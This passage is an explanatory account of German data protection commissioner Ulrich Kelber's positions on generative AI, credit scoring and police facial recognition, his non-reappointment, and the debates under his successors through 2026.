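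1. The teacher writes to the app company, the only party she can see. She relies on her GDPR rights to access, correction and deletion, which the Bundesregierung also named in June 2023 as remedies for false personal data from ChatGPT.
2. The company looks for the error in its own material, such as a stored document, and corrects it there if it can.
3. If the claim comes from the model, the company forwards her request through a procedure that the developer has had to set up and document.
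4. The developer stops the model from producing the claim, and the company tells her the result.
5. If nothing happens, she complains to the data protection authority in Hesse, which can tell from the rules whether the company or the developer is at fault.

Kelber warned that without such a procedure, she might have to approach every present and future operator of the same model. The EDPB and EDPS had noticed a related problem in 2021. The GDPR usually holds the business that uses an AI system responsible, not the one that built it, so the app company would have a duty to correct a model it cannot change.

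Kelber did not explain how the developer should make the correction, which is the hardest part. A language model has no editable entry for the teacher. A filter on her name might also suppress true statements about her or about other people with the same name, and further training might not remove the false claim reliably. If the model is open, the developer cannot correct copies that others have already downloaded. Kelber's proposal usefully makes the developer responsible, but in some cases the developer could only limit the damage.

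### Children, anonymity and labels

Kelber held that minors' personal data should in principle stay out of generative AI, because children often do not understand the risks and can consent only to a limited extent. He said developers should filter their training data and credibly show that the finished model contains no such data. He opposed any requirement that users identify themselves, because it would make anonymous use practically impossible. He preferred built-in limits like search engines' safe-search settings, along with lessons at school.

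These demands are hard to combine. Forum posts rarely state the writer's age, so a filter would miss many posts by children. A provider that also trains its model on users' chats cannot remove the children's chats without some idea of which users are children. It could most simply meet both demands by not training on users' chats at all, but Kelber did not propose this.

On fake images and texts, he put more trust in a legal duty to label mainly AI-generated media than in technology. Newspapers already credit photographers, and he thought a label could work in the same way. He considered three technical methods and found none of them sufficient:

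- **Watermarks in AI-generated content** need the provider's cooperation. Anyone who wants to deceive can use open software that adds none.
- **Signatures that cameras add to genuine photos** could link every picture to the camera's owner, which might endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. A key shared by all of a manufacturer's cameras would avoid this, but if it leaked, forgers could use it to make AI images look authentic.
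- **Detection software** is in a permanent race with the generators, which can learn to avoid the patterns it looks for. Propaganda also does much of its harm before anyone exposes it.

Kelber's objection to watermarks also applies to the labelling duty he proposed, because a propagandist will ignore it. He accepted this and claimed only that the duty would cover many relevant cases. One advantage of the duty is that an authority can penalise someone who leaves out a label, even if no software can prevent it. He also supported research into better technical methods, but put public education ahead of all these measures because people have to want to check what they see.

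### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Many AI researchers signed the letter, and the committee asked Kelber what he thought of it.

Kelber agreed with much of the letter. The BfDI statement supports its calls for robust regulation, competent supervisors, transparency, labelling and responsibility for harm caused by AI. Kelber also agreed that society should not leave decisions about AI to technology entrepreneurs without a democratic mandate. He disliked the idea that society must "adapt" to AI, because he thought AI should serve the public and respect its values. He doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much unless someone coordinated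 the work done during it.

Kelber rejected the letter's warning that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled, writing that they can be with suitable regulation and supervision.

That answer was about legal control, a state's power to restrict a system or hold its operator responsible. It did not address the letter's warning about technical control, which is whether a system reliably does what its developers intend.

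In the example of the teacher in Kassel, an authority could fine the developer or order it to take the model offline, even if nobody knew how to reliably remove the false claim.

A law can require reliable behaviour, but if developers do not know how to achieve it, the authorities can only restrict the system, for example with a pause, or keep it out of use. Kelber should have been more cautious, given his own remarks in Saarbrücken about how little developers can trace inside a self-learning system.

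### Credit scores and trade secrets

The EU's highest court strengthened the position of people subject to credit scoring. Credit agencies such as Germany's Schufa calculate how likely a person is to pay their debts and sell the result to banks and shops. An agency could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The court largely rejected this on 7 December 2023. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's choice depends decisively on it. The GDPR forbids such decisions, with narrow exceptions. The ruling also makes it harder for other AI operators to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

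The German government responded with a bill that set conditions for scoring in a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The bill barred agencies from using home addresses, data from social networks or payments into and out of bank accounts. In his written statement of 10 April 2024, the BfDI (2024) joined the DSK in asking lawmakers to consider excluding age and sex as well. They also wanted an independent body to certify that the behaviour an agency takes into account matters for the score. They wanted agencies to explain the main criteria whenever they pass on a score, even if the person has not asked.

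Another clause in the bill, however, would deny people the right of access to information about their data insofar as the answer would reveal a trade secret and the interest in secrecy outweighed their own interest. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2023), a data protection association, had quoted the clause from the interior ministry's draft.

Kelber and the DSK wanted to delete the provision that would let companies withhold information as a trade secret. They argued that the GDPR already protects the rights of others, but only when a person asks for a copy of their data. In the EDPB's view, this limit does not apply to the basic information a company must give about its processing, including the logic behind an automated decision. A German law that let companies withhold this information would therefore restrict people's rights more than the GDPR does.

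Gregor Thüsing, a law professor in Bonn, defended the clause at the Bundestag committee's hearing on 24 June 2024, arguing that it did little more than spell out the GDPR's existing limit. Because the right would lapse only "insofar" as a secret was at stake, he said, a company would still have to black out the secret parts and hand over the rest. Luisa Specht-Riemenschneider, also a law professor in Bonn and soon to succeed Kelber, disagreed, arguing that if the right did not exist in the first place, a company would not have to supply even a redacted answer.

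The wording supports Thüsing on redaction, but his defence leaves the clause with little purpose. If the clause only repeats the GDPR, Germany does not need it, and if it goes further, it probably breaches EU law. Boris Paal, a law professor invited by the Christian Democrats, also recommended deleting the clause, so the criticism did not come only from data protection officials and campaigners.

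The clause probably mattered less for credit scores than the debate suggested. Johannes Müller of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations believed it would not apply to scoring at all. He was more worried that companies in other fields would use it to refuse requests wholesale, leaving people to go through a long complaint process with the authorities.

The chair, Petra Pau, asked Kelber whether an authority could inspect the data on a person's behalf when a credit agency claimed secrecy. He replied that the states supervised these agencies and he supervised none himself, but that the responsible authority could check the data for plausibility even if it could not disclose them. Although such a check can uncover a wrong entry, it does not give the person the reasons they need to contest a score that is correctly calculated but unfair.

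The Bundestag did not pass the bill before the 2025 election. It adopted a new section 37a on scoring on 17 April 2026 as part of a consumer credit law, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). Its legal affairs committee presented the section as a legally secure and more consumer-friendly response to the court's ruling.

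## How his approach was judged and what followed, 2023 to 2026

Kelber's five-year term ended in early January 2024. The law allows one re-election and he wanted it, but the governing coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) did not put him forward again. He was still running the authority on a temporary basis in June, when he answered the Bundestag committee's question about credit scores.

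### Why there was no second term

In December 2023 Bärbel Bas, the president of the Bundestag, asked Kelber to stay on for up to six months until a successor took over. Konstantin Kuhle of the FDP and Konstantin von Notz of the Greens led the search and chose Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who belongs to no party. The Bundestag elected her on 16 May 2024, according to Hausding's *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2026).

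The legal news site LTO's *Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider soll neue Datenschutzbeauftragte werden* (2024) gave 6 July as the date by which Kelber had to leave office, while heise online's *Data Protection* gave 7 July. He was still in office on 25 June, when the BfDI issued a statement on data policy. His successor received her certificate of appointment only on 3 September, so the authority had no commissioner for about eight weeks. The plan for such a gap was for a senior official, Jürgen Müller, to lead the authority without the commissioner's powers at European level.

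The government gave no reason for passing Kelber over. On 19 March 2024, digital rights groups, computer scientists and others objected in an open letter, *Protest gegen die Beschädigung des Amtes des/der Bundesbeauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2024). The signatories included the Chaos Computer Club, the German Informatics Society and Peter Schaar, who had held the office from 2003 to 2013. They feared that future commissioners would conclude that a second term depends on political compliance rather than good work. They also pointed out that the GDPR requires a transparent appointment procedure and that Germany had none.

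A month later LTO reported, citing people in the coalition, that Kelber's party, the SPD, had refused him a second term. The SPD's parliamentary group declined to comment. In 2026, heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation* also attributed the decision to the SPD. Neither report explains the party's motive.

One suspected reason for the SPD's decision is Kelber's long dispute with the government over health data. In his statement on a bill to digitalise the health system, he demanded that the electronic patient record keep its end-to-end encryption. He also opposed letting the responsible bodies merely consult him where they had previously needed his agreement. In heise online's *Kelber on patient files*, he called it "completely wrong" to remove safety measures. The health minister, Karl Lauterbach, was a Social Democrat, which makes the suspicion plausible,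 but the link remains a guess. Kelber has continued the argument since leaving office. According to heise online's *Sharp reckoning on the ePA*, he told a doctors' association that the patient record was insecure and that politicians were squandering trust with superficial advertising.

The government gave no reason for replacing Kelber, so nobody could rule out that it was punishing him for his criticism. But no commissioner has a right to re-election, and a coalition may simply prefer someone else. If the government wanted a less critical commissioner, it didn't get one, since his successor, Specht-Riemenschneider, went on to criticize security legislation as sharply as he had.

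### The supporters' evidence

Kelber's supporters praised his expertise and independence. In *Checks and Balances*, an editorial in the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*, Fox (2024) called his legal and technical competence undisputed and his manner calm. Fox also cited Kelber's activity reports, which used traffic-light colours to rate the status of his recommendations from the year before. In the latest report, every rating was red. But the list of formal complaints and warnings to federal authorities had shrunk from ten pages to just under three, which Fox took as proof that supervision works.

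The red lights show that Kelber had little influence, at least over the ministries and lawmakers to whom he addressed his recommendations. The shorter list is more encouraging, but page counts are a crude measure. Agencies may have broken the law less often, or Kelber may have inspected less or settled more cases informally, which would fit his stated preference for advice.

Thomas Spaeing, who chairs BvD, the professional association of data protection officers, said in BvD's *BfDI* (2023) that Kelber had won the trust of business and always considered both citizens' rights and the sensible use of data. BvD's members make their living from data protection, so they are not neutral. But they also have to make the rules work inside companies and public bodies, and would have felt the effects of an impractical commissioner.

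### The critics and Kelber's replies

The business case against data protection rests largely on surveys. Fox cites one by Bitkom, which questioned 500 companies in late summer 2023. Of these, 69% saw the GDPR as a disadvantage against international competitors, 77% thought it out of touch with practice, and 86% said it had caused innovative projects to fail. It is impossible to tell from these answers whether a failed project was harmless or rightly stopped. They are also little help in judging Kelber, because the state authorities supervised most of these companies.

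Criticism of Kelber's approach was mostly polite and indirect. When the coalition chose his successor, the FDP's digital policy spokesman, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, expected her to bring new impetus to data protection and data use. In April 2025 Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom praised an "urgently needed" change of perspective at the BfDI, which now gave equal consideration to data protection and responsible data use (Bitkom, 2025). Dehmel did not name Kelber, but her remark makes sense only as a judgement on the years before. The broader complaint continued after his term. In autumn 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany must finally raise its "data treasure" to stay competitive, according to *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (Dachwitz, 2026).

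Kelber answered his critics in a farewell article on his authority's website, which heise online's *BfDI Kelber* summarised. He wrote that data protection officers were fans of digitalisation and hated fax machines. He was angriest about a claim by Andreas Scheuer, the transport minister from the Bavarian party CSU, after the deadly Ahr valley flood of 2021 that data protection was the reason people received no warning on their phones. Kelber replied that cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone within range of a mast, does not affect data protection at all. Germany had relied on warning apps instead, at the express wish of CSU ministers, and the official app reached only 11% of the population shortly before the flood.

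Kelber clearly had the stronger argument about the flood. He saw the episode as typical of politicians who blame data protection for failures elsewhere. But a single false accusation cannot show how often that happens, and it does not address the complaint of a company that abandoned a project because it could not work out what the GDPR allowed.

His second reply was that ministries did not use the confidential advice that his authority and the Federal Office for Information Security offered. With it, he wrote, they could drop a crazy idea early without losing face. His successor's experience supports the complaint that the government involved the BfDI too late. In September 2024 she regretted that it had sent out the wording of a major police bill without consulting her. But ministries have reason to be cautious, since the authority advising them may later have to object in public.

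Kelber answered the charge that data protection prevents the use of data by saying that the necessary technology had long existed, including encryption, pseudonymisation, anonymisation and good systems of access rights. These tools can make many projects safer, but they help less when the purpose is to identify or assess a particular person, as in police searches and credit scoring.

Kelber responded least to the criticism that supervisors are slow. Heise online noted that he barely discussed delays in handling cases and coordinating between authorities, and that he avoided asking whether official supervision is the best way to control companies. The criticism of slowness is fair, since his own authority took more than two years to answer Matthias Marx's letter about the police photos, even if an office error was to blame.

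The BfDI can still enforce the law forcefully where it has full powers. In 2025 it fined the telecommunications company Vodafone a total of €45 million, as heise online's *BfDI* reported. Specht-Riemenschneider nevertheless welcomed the growing number of people who sue for damages. She thought private lawsuits and official enforcement belonged side by side, which partly answers the question Kelber had avoided.

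### The government's Facebook page

In his best-known attempt at enforcement, Kelber ordered the Federal Press Office in February 2023 to close the federal government's Facebook page. He argued that a public body running such a page shares responsibility with Facebook's owner, Meta, for the data collected from visitors, and that the Press Office could not show that this collection was lawful. The Press Office sued. When Specht-Riemenschneider succeeded him, she saw no reason to abandon the case and said that only the courts could settle such questions, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*.

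In July 2025 the administrative court in Cologne, the court of first instance, ruled for the Press Office. It held that Meta alone had to obtain visitors' consent to its cookies and that the Press Office was not jointly responsible. Kelber's position had some basis in case law, since the EU's highest court had found in 2018 that operators of Facebook pages share responsibility with the company. But the case shows how little an order may achieve even where the BfDI has the power to issue one. The page was still online more than two years after Kelber told the government to close it.

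### The police bills of 2024 and 2026

The Bundestag took up facial recognition again soon after Kelber left. A bill of September 2024 would have allowed the BKA and the Federal Police to compare a face with publicly accessible pictures on the internet. Investigators with a photo of an unknown suspect could, for example, have searched social media for other pictures of the same person. Anyone with a picture online could have been included in the search, without cameras scanning a station as they had at Südkreuz.

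Specht-Riemenschneider (2024), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, thought the plan incompatible with the AI Act, which forbids AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The police therefore could not create such a database, and it was generally agreed that they should not become customers of companies such as Clearview AI. They would have to collect the pictures from the internet again for every search, which she considered unrealistic with current technology.

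She also objected to the number of uninvolved people the police could search for. If someone filmed a crime at a public festival, investigators could run the faces of many visitors through the software just to find witnesses. The bill's data analysis provisions went further and would have let the BKA permanently merge its data before any particular investigation. A person who reported a burglary would stay in this "super-database" for at least ten years if nobody solved the case. Specht-Riemenschneider considered such a permanent database unconstitutional.

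Kelber had supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, whereas she mostly proposed ways to narrow the facial recognition bill, such as a shorter list of serious crimes and immediate deletion of data that could not serve as evidence. The DSK took a similar line that month. It found existing law insufficient and called for specific, proportionate rules if lawmakers considered the technology essential, according to heise online's *Automated facial recognition*. Timing probably explains much of the change. The AI Act had just settled how far the European ban would go, so detailed criticism of a German bill was more likely to succeed than another call for a complete ban.

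The bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, but the idea did not. On 12 March 2026 the justice and interior ministries of the next government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, presented new drafts. The federal bar association criticised them in the Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), and judged that they went further than the earlier bill. Among other things, the justice ministry's draft would

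- allow searches for witnesses under the same conditions as searches for suspects;
- treat pictures as public even if a user must register or pay to see them;
- require no judge's approval for a biometric search;
- let the police use AI to analyse data from separate investigations together.

The draft excluded comparison with live data, but the lawyers noted that it also loosened the limit on which crimes qualified. The 2024 version would have let police use facial recognition only for crimes on a fixed list, which Specht-Riemenschneider already thought too broad. The new draft gave the same list only as an example, so other crimes "of considerable significance" would also qualify. The lawyers warned that even people without a social media account could turn up in a search because they were in the background of someone else's photo.

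The drafts met Kelber's demand for a statute on software such as VeRA, but only partly met his demand that the statute specify which data the software may use. The justice ministry's draft listed broad categories, such as case files and police information systems, but the bar association said it left state legislatures and the police considerable freedom to decide what goes into them.

Specht-Riemenschneider announced her resignation for health reasons on 17 March 2026 but stayed until her successor took over. When she presented her last activity report in May, she said security powers were growing to an intensity she did not consider permissible in Germany. The government also wanted to take supervision of the intelligence services away from the BfDI. She called this "complete nonsense" and said the foreign intelligence service had 6,500 staff, while her authority had three people to supervise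 it.

### Who supervises AI in Germany

Kelber's proposal that data protection authorities should supervise AI fared no better. In May 2024 the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, backed the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, post and energy. Specht-Riemenschneider sided with Kelber when she took office, arguing that the data protection authorities had the expertise and independence the AI Act requires and that using them would be comparatively cheap.

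The next government chose the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI, and its draft law extended the agency's oversight to high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. According to the draft, data protection authorities focus primarily on fundamental rights. In the state data protection authorities' *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), Berlin commissioner Meike Kamp replied that the authorities were being denied a role precisely because they protected those rights. She argued that EU law had already given them this oversight and that Germany could not decide otherwise.

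Kamp's first point is strong, because in these fields the main danger of a faulty system is that it violates someone's rights. Her legal claim goes too far, because the AI Act also allows a different body if it meets the same conditions of independence. The dispute should therefore be about whether the government's arrangement would meet them. The state authorities accepted that other bodies could oversee other products, so they were asking for less than Kelber and his European colleagues had in 2021.

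By March 2026 the bill was before the Bundestag and still put the Federal Network Agency in charge of these sensitive fields, at least for federal bodies. The BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) disputed the government's claim that data protection authorities had no experience with product regulation, but focused on how those authorities and the agency would work together. Specht-Riemenschneider proposed that data protection authorities write binding guidelines for simple cases, which the Federal Network Agency would apply itself. In complex cases, the agency would have to obtain their assessment and take it into account.

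Under this proposal, if a federal agency bought software that ranks travellers for border checks, the Federal Network Agency would examine it as a product and the BfDI would assess whether it may process the travellers' data. This would avoid contradictory decisions, provided the two authorities agreed on which cases were complex. It would also preserve some of the influence Kelber had wanted for the BfDI, but not the power to make the decision.

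Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI that these authorities are supposed to enforce. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, data protection authorities must rely mainly on the GDPR, which still applies to AI that processes personal data and which Kelber called a solid basis in 2019.

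### A commissioner for data use

Moritz Hennemann, a law professor, has headed the authority since late September 2026. Before the election, Rath (2026) reported in *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* that the Christian Democrats had proposed him and that the SPD also intended to vote for him. According to Dachwitz's *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt* (2026), he is known for business-oriented data protection. The coalition has considered adding "data use" to the title of his office.

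At his first press conference, on 6 October, Hennemann promised to be neither especially strict nor especially lax in his supervision. He repeated his predecessor's constitutional objections to the intelligence reform but welcomed plans to make the GDPR easier to understand and apply. He hoped a reform would remove legal uncertainty about training AI. Kelber had told the Bundestag in 2023 that training on personal data needs a legal basis like any other processing. A clearer rule could put that principle into practice or weaken it, depending on which data it lets developers use and whether people can object.

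Hennemann also supported the government's plan to transfer supervision of private companies from the states to the BfDI, provided the BfDI received the staff for it. The states and their data protection authorities oppose the plan. It would allow the federal commissioner to investigate AI companies such as OpenAI himself, which Kelber could not do when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023.
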